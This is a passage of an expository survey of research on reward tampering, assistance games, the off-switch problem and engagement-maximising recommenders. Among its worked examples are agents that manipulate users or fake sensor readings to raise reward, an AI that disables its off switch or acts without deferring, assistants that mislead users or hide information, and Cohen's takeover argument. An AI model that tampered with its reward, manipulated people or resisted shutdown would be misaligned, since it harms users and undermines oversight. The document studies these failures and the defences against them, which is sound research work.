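Manipulating is worth more than 0.7 whenever p is below one third. At p = 0.5 it is worth 0.55, so the assistant helps, but at p = 0.2 it is worth 0.82, so the assistant manipulates, expecting to do the person good. Designers could prevent this by specifying how each kind of situation distorts the signal. Everitt and Hutter fear that this would be too hard in most contexts, and the distortions caused by a user's moods seem at least as hard to specify as those of the sensors they had in mind.

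### A rule against expected tampering

The simplest evidence-based agent learns from every signal as if it were accurate, which corresponds to p = 0 in the example above. Everitt and Hutter prove that this agent ranks actions exactly as a standard reinforcement learner does, so it is no better than an agent that maximises the signal.

In one chess example, an agent can reach a neutral position, which is worth 0, or lose the game. It believes there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that losing is worth +1. The agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report 1. That reading is only consistent with losing being good, so the agent expects a value of 1 from the plan. It has manufactured evidence for the goal that is easier to satisfy. Methods that learn from people's actions or advice, including straightforward versions of inverse reinforcement learning,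 have the same weakness, so treating human behaviour as information does not by itself rule out wireheading.

Everitt and Hutter's solution restricts which actions the agent may take. The agent can predict the next signal in two ways: from its model of the world, including what its sensors will do, or from its beliefs about the person's values, assuming an accurate report. It may take an action only if the two predictions match in every state the action might lead to. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. You learn whether there is milk by looking, but deciding to look should not change how likely you think it is, and holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes is cheating.

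Under the restriction, the chess agent values losing at (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3 and prefers the neutral position. The rule would also stop the assistant in the debt example. Its model of the world predicts a signal of 1.0 with certainty, while its beliefs about the person's values allow for either 1.0 or 0.1. These predictions differ unless p is 0, so the rule forbids manipulation even at p = 0.2, where manipulation has the higher expected value.

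Everitt and Hutter also tested the idea in a toy model with 20 states, one for each combination of five situations and four ways of treating the signal. The reinforcement learner always chose a state that reported the maximum reward of 3. The restricted agent calculated the probabilities of ten possible utility functions to high precision, and under most settings the rule let it choose only states with accurate signals.

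The test is small, and the proof covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. The rule removes the incentive to tamper, but the agent could still tamper by accident, and someone else could tamper with the signal. In the chess example, the rule even permits a sensor that always reports 0. Designers also need to know that the signal is accurate in some situations so that they can set the agent's initial beliefs. That is feasible for a chess judge, but it is much harder to be sure that a particular smile was sincere.

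### Whether the signal can show what it stands for

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent that learns its goal from observations can never separate a message from what it refers to. If people send a large reward to show that they are satisfied with something, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that".

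An assistant that learns from thumbs-up ratings might suppose that its goal is to give useful answers, or that its goal is to have thumbs-ups recorded on a server. The two hypotheses make the same predictions as long as useful answers earn the ratings. The assistant could test them by getting a thumbs-up recorded without giving a useful answer. If its reward goes up, that counts against usefulness being the goal. Nothing it observes could count in the same way against recorded thumbs-ups being the goal, because every reward it learns about has come through the server.

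Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* assumes an agent that is at least as good as a human at thinking up explanations of its environment and that sensibly weighs what it gains and loses by learning. The agent must not start with a strong bias against the idea that the physical signal is the goal, and it must lose little by testing that idea. Cohen also assumes that an agent with enough options can probably do anything we cannot rule out in theory, and that a very advanced agent can beat a weaker opponent. He uses these assumptions to argue that such an agent would cause everyone to die. An assistant could tamper with one user's ratings under much weaker assumptions.

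Some of the assumptions can fail. Cohen accepts that an agent that has only ever seen chessboards might never consider the computer that records its wins. But a personal assistant works in the world where its ratings come from, so its experience cannot be restricted in this way. An agent that cares only about the near future has less time to benefit from an experiment, and so less reason to run one. But flattery can earn a reward within a single message, so a short horizon does little to protect users from it. An agent that has stopped learning cannot run the experiment at all. However, Cohen expects developers to want continual learning, and Silver and Sutton's proposal to keep adjusting a system to users' reported satisfaction would require it.

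Other critics reject the premise that a reinforcement learner tries to get reward (see *Reward is not the optimization target*). They point out that people do not spend their lives maximising dopamine. Cohen replies that some tasks cannot be done well without pursuing reward deliberately. For example, an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each, has to work out what produces reward in each game and then do it. He expects an agent that has found this strategy useful to try it elsewhere. He also thinks people are a poor comparison because many human desires are innate. People feel sexual attraction, for instance, before they have any experience of sex.

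The reply about video games is persuasive for agents that must learn their goals from rewards as they go. It is weaker for a system that formed its aims during training and no longer receives rewards, since that system may never have needed to work out where its rewards came from.

### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, separates an easy problem of wireheading from a hard one. In the easy problem, an AI tampers with its own reward or with the part of itself that evaluates outcomes. The solution is to have the AI judge every plan with its current evaluator. A plan to rewrite the evaluator so that it gives everything full marks would then score badly, because the current evaluator would judge the predicted result, in which only the marks have improved. Dewey showed how to combine this approach with uncertainty about the right utility function,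 so that the AI can still learn.

The hard problem arises when the evaluator refers to a person. If an assistant's evaluator gives high marks to whatever its user approves of, the assistant has no reason to rewrite the evaluator, but it can still earn high marks by changing the user. Training against the easy problem does not help, because an AI that has learned to leave its own reward circuitry alone could still manipulate people.

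Everitt and Hutter's model treats the person's evaluation function u as fixed, so it does not settle the hard problem either. If an assistant persuades someone to love a life they used to find empty, their new enthusiasm could be a distortion of the old u or an accurate report of a new one. Hibbard's repair uses the old u, which would prevent the brain surgery but could also count against therapy whose benefits the person can appreciate only afterwards.

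Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, suggests a different approach in *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, a review of Russell's book. Turner doubts that an AI could reliably locate the human in its model of the world and allow for that human's mistakes. He thinks it would be safer for the AI to predict how a person would rate each possible action after long consideration, and take the action with the highest predicted rating. The AI would not be trying to obtain a rating afterwards, so it would gain nothing by changing the person. Turner expects prediction errors to make the AI less useful without turning it against people. Commenters on the review pointed out that the AI would still have to learn what long consideration means for a particular person, and that it might have reason to hide anything it had learned that its user would rather it did not know.

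## Assistance games and learning a person's utility

In Hibbard's and Turner's designs, the AI works out what a person would say, whereas in an assistance game the person is a second player who can explain, correct and refuse while the AI is still learning what they want.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game by these parts:

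- a set of states of the world, s
- a set of actions for the person, a_H, and another for the AI, a_R
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both actions
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), in which θ stands for what the person wants
- a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ
- a discount factor γ for later rewards

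The game begins with a random draw of a state and of θ. The person sees θ and the AI does not. At every step both players choose an action, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The best pair of policies has the highest expected total

E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

where R₀ is the reward at the first step, R₁ the reward at the second, and so on. In the snack example, θ could be the weight the person gives to health compared with taste, and their actions would include ordering, complaining and explaining. Utility in this literature usually means how much the person prefers an outcome.

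A simpler method would be to watch the person, infer their reward function and then maximise it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two faults in this. First, an AI that adopted a coffee drinker's reward function would try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the AI the permanent objective of satisfying the person's reward function, whatever it turns out to be. Second, the method assumes that people behave as if the AI were not there, which is a harder problem. Someone who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches teaches it very little. The robot would learn more if the person showed it where the spare coffee is, or if it asked what the button with the steam symbol does.

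One of their examples shows why teaching helps. A person makes two items of office supplies, in any mix of paperclips and staples. A robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52. A person who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04 in total. The robot would take this as a preference for paperclips and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.04, but the robot can infer that they are nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person teaches and the robot learns, without either having that as a separate goal, because they share a reward that only the person can see.

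### When it pays to ask first

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to one decision. An AI can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the AI off. Unless the person is perfectly rational, an AI that is certain of its objective has a reason to disable the switch, because it cannot achieve the objective while it is off. An AI that is unsure what the person wants can learn from being stopped.

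An example of Russell's, which Neth retells in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), concerns an assistant called Rob that could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's utility for her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking is therefore worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice likes the idea, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Asking is worth

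0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

The extra 8 is the average loss that her refusals prevent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a rational person is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad. The proof requires the person's answer to depend on their utility. If Alice decided by tossing a coin, asking would be worth 5, and Rob should book without asking.

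Real answers are somewhere in between. Let e be the probability that Alice's answer is wrong, so that she refuses a hotel she would like or accepts one she would not. Asking is then worth

0.6 × 30 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−20) × e = 18 − 26e

At e = 0.1 this is 15.4. It falls to 10 when e is about 0.31, and beyond that Rob does better by booking without asking. If the numbers measure how good the hotel would be for Alice, then e is the chance that her approval and her welfare disagree. Deferring to her approval serves her welfare better than acting alone only while that chance is below about 31%.

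A craving causes errors in one direction only. Suppose a person never refuses something good for them but accepts something bad with probability f. For the hotel, asking is worth 18 − 8f, which never falls below 10, so asking is better than booking without asking unless f is 1, when the two are equal. The snack order is different if the assistant has reason to think it will probably do harm. If its value ranges evenly from −60 to 40, ordering without asking is worth −10, not ordering is worth 0, and asking is worth 8 − 18f, which is negative once f passes 0.44. The assistant could then serve the person better by neither asking nor ordering. This argument for paternalism depends on how accurately the assistant estimates f and the harm.

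Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people should not have an off switch. They write that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to offer a toddler a big red off button on the way to preschool. They also model an adult who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. In that model, the AI has more reason to defer when it is less certain and the person is more reliable.

### Neth's objections

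Neth changes the example so that Rob is more confident, with a range from −10 to 90. Booking is now worth 40 and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. With an error rate of e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so Rob books without asking if the error rate is above about 1.2%. For any error rate above zero, Rob will book without asking if he is confident enough. Alice might give a wrong answer because she is being strategic or deceiving herself, or Rob might mishear her.

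Rob still has a reason to listen to her answer, but it can listen without deferring. At an error rate of 2%, Rob expects about 39.7 if it must obey the answer and 40 if it is free to ignore it, because it would then book no matter what she said.

Ignoring an unreliable answer can be rational, and Neth grants that this looks acceptable when Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying a person's preferences exactly. If deference depends on the AI's initial beliefs, designers have to get those right, which is presumably just as hard. In Neth's high-stakes case, also from Russell, an AI is confident in a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange, and it carries out the plan without asking.

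An AI might also not value learning. The proof assumes that the AI maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can rationally refuse free information, because the information might mislead it. Exact updating is computationally intractable, so a realistic agent should have some doubt about how it will update.

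These objections show that deference is not guaranteed, but they do not show how often an assistant would fail to defer. The failures matter most when an action is irreversible. A company could require confirmation for every hotel booking, but the AI would then be following a fixed rule rather than deferring because of its own uncertainty. An AI might also defer out of respect for the request itself, regardless of what it can learn from it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent that cares about respecting human preferences would probably not be indifferent between complying with a request to shut down and blocking it, even if everything afterwards were the same.

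### Behaviour cannot separate goals from mistakes

Rob needs an estimate of e but cannot get one from Alice's behaviour alone. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain behaviour using a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions, and for any reward function, some planner would produce those actions from it.

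Take someone who orders ice cream every Thursday. Each of these explanations fits all their orders, including every order they would place in situations that never arise:

- They want ice cream and choose well.
- They want to avoid ice cream and always pick the worst option for themselves.
- They want nothing, and order by a reflex that no goal affects.
- They care more about health than taste, but give in to a craving.

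When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The first three explanations in the list are about as short as any can be, because each adds almost nothing to a record of the behaviour. The fourth is longer because it has to specify how strong the craving is and when it comes. Real biases involve many such details. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine.

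Part of this argument is open to doubt, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that any sensible explanation must be complex. But they prove that, in any reasonable language, every explanation has a counterpart of similar length in which the person wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way. We therefore cannot use simplicity to choose between the two.

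People nevertheless judge each other's mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that an AI would need some of these too. They call these assumptions normative because observation cannot supply them. For example, a designer might assume that a rule someone makes calmly in January is better evidence of their goals than a food order they place when hungry. A designer who adds this assumption has partly decided what is good for the user.

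An assistant that misunderstands how people make choices can harm them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates people who are still finding out which options they like. An assistant that correctly modelled their learning improved most people's results, but one that treated their early experiments as nearly perfect choices could leave them worse off than having no assistant. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) avoids having to infer what a person wants by training an AI to increase how much the person's actions can affect what happens.

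### Vegetables for taste or for health

Even a rational choice may not show whether a person values something for itself or for what it leads to. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, her assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. Common methods of reward learning miss this difference because they assume that a person compares two short episodes only by the rewards they contain. When each comparison covers a single step, the learned reward matches the person's estimate of long-term value.

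The paper's three-state model shows how much harm this can do. To illustrate, suppose Alice spends most of her time at home, where a day is worth 0. Each day there is a 1 in 100 chance that she can start packing for a trip. A day of packing is worth −1, and the trip lasts a day and is worth 100. A full cycle takes 102 days on average and yields 99, or about 0.97 a day. Now suppose her assistant has learned the right values except for packing, which it values at 5 because she packs so readily. It calculates that the cycle is worth about 1.03 a day and packing every day is worth 5, so it keeps her packing forever. The true value of this is −1 a day, the worst result the model allows.

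The proof covers only this model, but the model's features are common. The trip is very rewarding but rare, and the packing is unpleasant but always available. Unlike someone under silent observation, the person in an assistance game can remedy the problem by telling the assistant why she packs.

### An assistance game in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved only very small assistance games. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft. Only the person sees the house's blueprint. The building area measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks and allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Both players gain a point when either correctly places or removes a block, and lose one when either makes a mistake.

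A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Most of its early guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this might give it an incentive to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. This search requires a way to calculate how each move changes the game and the score. In an assistance game, both depend on the person's hidden goal. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict the person's next action and each block of the finished house, and plans using those predictions.

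Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant with a simulated person. They built eight versions of this simulation, some using 18 recorded sessions with five players. Those built on the assumption that people choose almost optimally predicted real actions poorly and produced the worst assistants. The version they kept combined imitation of the recorded players with some planning.

The researchers compared AssistanceZero with two alternatives. One worked like autocomplete for programmers, acting when it was confident about what the person would do next. The other was that same model trained further on recordings of an expert human assistant, a step that corresponds to the stage before human feedback in chatbot training.

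| Assistant | Actions the simulated person needed | Share of the house the assistant built | Real participants' rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Autocomplete | 240 | 2% | not tested |
| Trained on expert recordings | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | not tested | not tested | 4.0 |

The ratings come from 16 participants. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, once alone and once with each of three assistants. They did not know which assistant they had. With AssistanceZero, they needed significantly fewer actions than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After a player broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break several others.

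This shows that researchers can train a useful assistant under real uncertainty about the goal, but not that assistance games beat RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues ran no full RLHF comparison, because raters would struggle to judge single moves, such as a step to the left. The task also avoids the identification problem, because the researchers supplied a fixed blueprint and the computer could check every block against it during training.

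For chatbots, they suggest replacing the blueprint with written task descriptions. One language model would play the user and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task, so an assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low score. The chatbot would then learn to satisfy the judge's interpretation of the task, and whoever wrote the descriptions would decide what users want.

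### When a helpful assistant hides information

In the original assistance game, both players see the whole state of the world. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption and ask whether an assistant with exactly the person's goals would ever restrict what the person sees. They call an action interfering if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the person more information.

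If the assistant knows nothing that the person does not, it never needs to interfere. In one example, an assistant's software installation succeeds half the time, and the assistant can turn on a log that shows whether it did. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 if the software works and loses 2 if it does not. Without the log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person does nothing and gets 0. With the log, they run it only when the software works and get 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns on the log, which reveals its own failures. By contrast, earlier work cited by Emmons and colleagues found that RLHF can create an incentive to hide error messages.

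The result changes when the assistant has private information. Suppose a person asks for a list of available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with their other software. If it has no other way to tell them, the best it can do is remove the incompatible versions from the list. Any version the person then chooses will be compatible. If they know that the assistant filters the list, they learn more from the shorter list than they would from the full one. The assistant doesn't need to filter if it can send messages, provided that sending them has no downside and the person understands them.

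In a more troubling case, the assistant misleads a person to learn their preferences. The person has to choose between two similar computers, and either choice would reveal only a minor preference. The assistant disguises one as a different type of machine, so that the choice reveals a major preference, which it uses in later decisions. This can be the assistant's best policy when the person picks whatever looks better at the time, but asking them would achieve the same thing without misleading them. Emmons and colleagues prove that neither disguise nor filtering is necessary when the person and the assistant can communicate freely.

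Even without private information, hiding some details can help someone who makes mistakes. Suppose one of two settings is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a summary shows only which is better. If people choose by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, they make more mistakes when the difference is small. With the summary, they compare an average value of 4 with 0, pick the better setting 98% of the time and average 3.93. With the manual, they average 3.86, because they pick the better setting only 73% of the time when it is worth 1. The gain from the summary is small and depends on people making mistakes in just this way.

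Emmons and colleagues also simulated a shop with five products, in which the person knew half of each product's value and the assistant knew the other half for some products. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which in effect made the choice for them. As the person became more reliable, hiding products did more harm, because it also removed products they knew about. When the assistant had no information of its own, hiding products only did harm.

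All these benefits depend on the assistant sharing the person's goal. An assistant that is wrong about the goal could filter a menu just as confidently, and the person's choices could not correct the mistake because they cannot order a dish that has been removed. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could show when they are interfering and let users override the interference.

### Preference, welfare and change

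*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists Russell's three principles for assistance games. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, so these preferences define the utility in the game. The machine is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

Mathematically, θ could also stand for the person's welfare. But the game assumes that the person knows θ, and people can be wrong about what is good for them. If neither player knows θ, the proof that asking never hurts no longer applies, since it requires a person whose answers match their utility. An assistant could also become more confident than the person about what is good for them, and under the model it should then act without asking, as the car does with the toddler. Treating θ as the person's preferences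 avoids this, but the assistant may then have to help someone do what is bad for them.

The definition also keeps θ fixed. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets θ change from round to round and scores each round by the person's preference at that moment. This works for someone who gets bored with a favourite meal, but it does not settle the snack order, because the January and March preferences each count only in their own month. Neth raises but sets aside the possibility that Rob's proposal would change what Alice wants, which might give Rob an incentive to make her preferences easier to satisfy.

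## A model of a platform that maximises engagement

A guest at a party eats nearly all the potato chips in the bowl in front of them, so the host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl. The guest may want more, or may have been hoping that someone would move the bowl out of reach. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to explain why many people regret the time they spend on online platforms. Its model leaves out the common explanation, that platforms earn money from attention, and assumes a platform that aims only to make its users happy. Like the host, the platform can observe how much people consume but not how much good it does them. Unlike the person in an assistance game, its users cannot explain themselves.

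The host mistakenly relies on revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want. Present bias is one reason this assumption fails. In a common model of it, people multiply every future benefit and harm by a number below 1, say 0.7. Suppose a late-night video has a value of 4 while it plays, and the tiredness it causes the next day has a value of −5. A week ahead, both are in the future, so the person values the plan at 0.7 × (4 − 5) = −0.7 and decides against it. On the night, only the tiredness is in the future, so they value the video at 4 − (0.7 × 5) = 0.5 and press play, and the platform records only this second decision.

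The gap can also go in the opposite direction, when people ask for things they never use. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, report that one of them chose the nearly four-hour film *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.

### Two systems and four quantities

Kleinberg and colleagues divide the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 looks ahead and decides whether to visit the platform at all. The user sees posts or videos one at a time. If an item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. The model has four quantities:

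- value, v: what an average item is worth to system 2 while it is still interested
- outside option, W: what the user could get by spending the same time on something else
- span, q: the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more
- moreishness, p: the probability that an item appeals to system 1

Utility here means how good a visit is by system 2's standards. A visit has two phases. The first lasts until system 2 has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. In the second phase, system 2 gets nothing from the items and loses W on each, but the user cannot leave until an item fails to appeal to system 1. This phase lasts at least one item with probability p, at least two with probability p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p) items on average. Therefore:

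expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, system 2 stays away and both are 0.

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and the platform tries out increasingly moreish content.

| Moreishness p | Expected session length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 15 | 0 |
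| above 10/11 | 0 | 0 |

The platform would see sessions triple in length and count every increase as a success, until the user suddenly quit. Sessions are longest at the point where a visit is worth nothing to the user. Kleinberg and colleagues compare quitting suddenly to going "cold turkey", and remark that people who publicly announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

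The model optimistically assumes that users can accurately estimate what a visit will be worth, including the effect of their own impulses. A user who expected to stop after five items each time would keep coming back, and at p = 0.95 would lose 9 on every visit.

### Why session data are not enough

Sessions can also get longer because the content has improved. Take two feeds with the same v and W as before. One has a span of 0.8 and a moreishness of 0.6, and the other has these values swapped. Sessions on both last 6.5 items on average, and each session length has the same probability on both feeds, because the total does not depend on which phase the items belong to. But a visit to the first feed is worth 8.5 and a visit to the second is worth 1. The platform could not tell from session lengths, however many it recorded, which feed it was running. This is a version of the problem of separating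 people's goals from their mistakes.

The formula for session length does not include value. If v rises from 3 to 4 when p is 0, a visit is worth 15 instead of 10 but still lasts five items. A well-meaning outsider with the same data would do no better. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a browser plug-in that re-ranks a feed for its user's benefit; it too would have to favour whatever the user engages with.

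Engagement can be a poor guide to utility even when users have no impulses. A long series of instructional videos may keep someone watching because it takes a long time to get to the point. With p at 0, a span of 0.9 and a value of 1.5, a visit lasts ten items and is worth 5, whereas in the original example it lasts five items and is worth 10. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if one kind of content produces more engagement but less utility than another, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value. If nothing on a platform is very moreish and everything has about the same value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility.

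### When engagement and welfare rise together

Content that appeals to system 1 is often more enjoyable for system 2 as well. Suppose value rises with moreishness, so that v = 3 + 0.8p, and the other numbers stay the same. Utility then climbs from 10 at p = 0 to 11 at p = 0.5, while the average session grows from five items to six. Up to this point, the platform is right to pursue engagement. By p = 0.75, sessions last eight items and utility is back to 10. Utility falls to 0 at about p = 0.93, when sessions last nearly 19 items. Session length rises smoothly throughout, so the platform can't detect the turning point from it.

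The result depends on how fast value rises. With these numbers, even a little moreishness would make users worse off if the 0.8 were 0.2 or less. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore do not recommend removing everything that appeals to impulse. A platform can serve more of its valuable content automatically, and it need not ban content that appeals mainly to impulse.

### Telling chips from salad

The paper suggests that a platform survey users after a session and compare their satisfaction with how long they stayed. If span is greater than moreishness and v is more than twice W, longer sessions should go with higher utility. In the example with p = 0.9, expected utility rises until a session reaches about nine items and then falls. A session of 22 items or more leaves the user worse off than not visiting. A platform that found this pattern could conclude that its content was both valuable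 and very moreish.

The platform could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. In the same example, they wanted five items and consumed 14. The difference of nine is p/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.9. But a platform should not simply minimise unwanted time, because that time is also zero for people who never visit.

The number of visitors is also informative, since people with better things to do leave first. A visit is worthwhile for anyone whose outside option is below 2.5 when p = 0.5, but the limit falls to about 1.07 when p = 0.9. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the content is probably becoming more like chips.

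Some interface features both reveal and change moreishness. The model treats a reminder to take a break as an item with little value or moreishness that leaves system 2 as interested as before. Suppose such reminders have a value and moreishness of 0 and a span of 1, and replace one item in ten at random. In the feed with p = 0.9, they shorten the average session from 14 items to 9.8 and raise utility from 1 to 5.2. In the feed with p = 0, they lower utility from 10 to 9.4. A large drop in viewing after a platform introduces reminders therefore suggests that impulse was keeping people there. Autoplay has the opposite effect because it gives system 2 fewer chances to step in. If it increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

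Kleinberg and colleagues also consider how many videos a platform should offer at once. A longer menu gives system 2 a better best option, but it is also more likely to include a video that system 1 chooses before system 2 can. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of triggering system 1 in this way, the chance that at least one does is 41% with five thumbnails and 65% with ten. Maximising engagement tends to produce menus longer than is best for the user. It can also produce menus that are too short, because a user who fears getting drawn in is quicker to leave.

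### Models that infer considered preferences

Later researchers have looked for signals that reflect system 2 more than a click does. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, who work at Meta, use return visits. They assume that an impulsive session makes someone more likely to come back soon, while a useful one has a longer-lasting effect. The rate at which a user returns is

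rate = μ + Σ (a₁b₁e^(−b₁s) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂s))

Here μ is a base rate, the sum runs over all past visits, and s is the time since each one. The numbers a₁ and a₂ measure how strongly a visit appealed to system 1 and system 2, and b₁ and b₂ are the rates at which these two effects fade. In most of the simulations b₁ is 4 and b₂ is 1, so after one unit of time the impulsive effect has fallen to 2% of its initial value and the useful one to 37%.

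Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data on visits can separate the effects of impulse and utility, provided that the effects fade at different speeds and the content varies enough. On artificial data, recommendations based on estimated utility did as well as the set-up allowed. Recommendations based on engagement did only about half as well once impulse and utility conflicted even slightly. When the two effects faded at the same speed, the estimates of users' preferences were very inaccurate. This is a serious weakness because habits can last. If someone returned every night for years out of compulsion, the method would count those visits as evidence that the platform benefits them. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addiction.

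Anwar and colleagues compare what people choose with how they rate it afterwards. They call an item's inherent value enrichment and its immediate appeal temptation, and assume that enrichment affects ratings more than it affects choices. They also account for what the person would otherwise do. Suppose a user gives enrichment a weight of 0.25 and temptation a weight of 0.75, and picks whatever has the highest total.

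| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture video | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cat video | 1 | 8 | 6.25 |
| Online gambling (off the platform) | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Studying for an exam (off the platform) | 9 | 3 | 4.5 |

Recommending the most enriching item does not always enrich the user most, because they may ignore it. If the user would otherwise gamble, they will ignore the lecture and gamble. The cat video would at least prevent that, but the popular science show is best. If they would otherwise study, the show does harm by keeping them from studying, so the platform should recommend the lecture, because they will turn it down and study.

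In simulations with 1,000 users, this method beat recommenders based on enrichment, temptation, ratings or clicks alone. It also did best in a test using real film ratings, but that dataset did not record which films people had been offered. Anwar and colleagues therefore simulated the offers, and the simulated users chose films according to the paper's own model. The results show that the method works if people behave as the model describes.

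Users can also try to train the algorithm themselves. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, imagines someone who wants calm music while working but is easily distracted by a favourite singer. The listener can discourage the algorithm from playing the singer by refusing to listen, but they then give up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Suppose a calm song is worth 10 and the singer's songs are worth 8. If other listeners' tastes push the algorithm toward the singer, refusing is worthwhile only for someone who looks more than

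10/(10 − 8) = 5

recommendations ahead. If the singer's songs were worth 9.5, it would take 20. A button that signals disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. If the singer holds the listener's attention twice as long as calm music and pressing the button costs 1, looking 3.5 recommendations ahead is enough. Without such a button, the people who find it hardest to think ahead have the least influence over what they see.

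*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) tests another design, which gives the platform two conflicting objectives. One module gains reward when a user accepts a recommendation, and the other loses reward when a session goes on too long. The test used simulated users who act partly from habit and partly from planning. When the recommender only maximised engagement, most users who found most of the content addictive developed addiction-like behaviour. The combined system led to more balanced use, but many users eventually left the platform. Balanced use became more stable when both modules learned from every interaction. The researchers themselves decided which simulated activities were healthy.

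Tests with real people are rarer. *Compass* (2026) describes a tool that lets people write down what they want from a feed, such as "Beatles History", and revise it while they scroll. Its users rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent than users of a baseline version did, but neither difference was statistically significant. Users of the tool made 73 of their 92 revisions directly in the feed, which suggests that people will state considered preferences if it takes little effort.

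### Is system 2 the real self?

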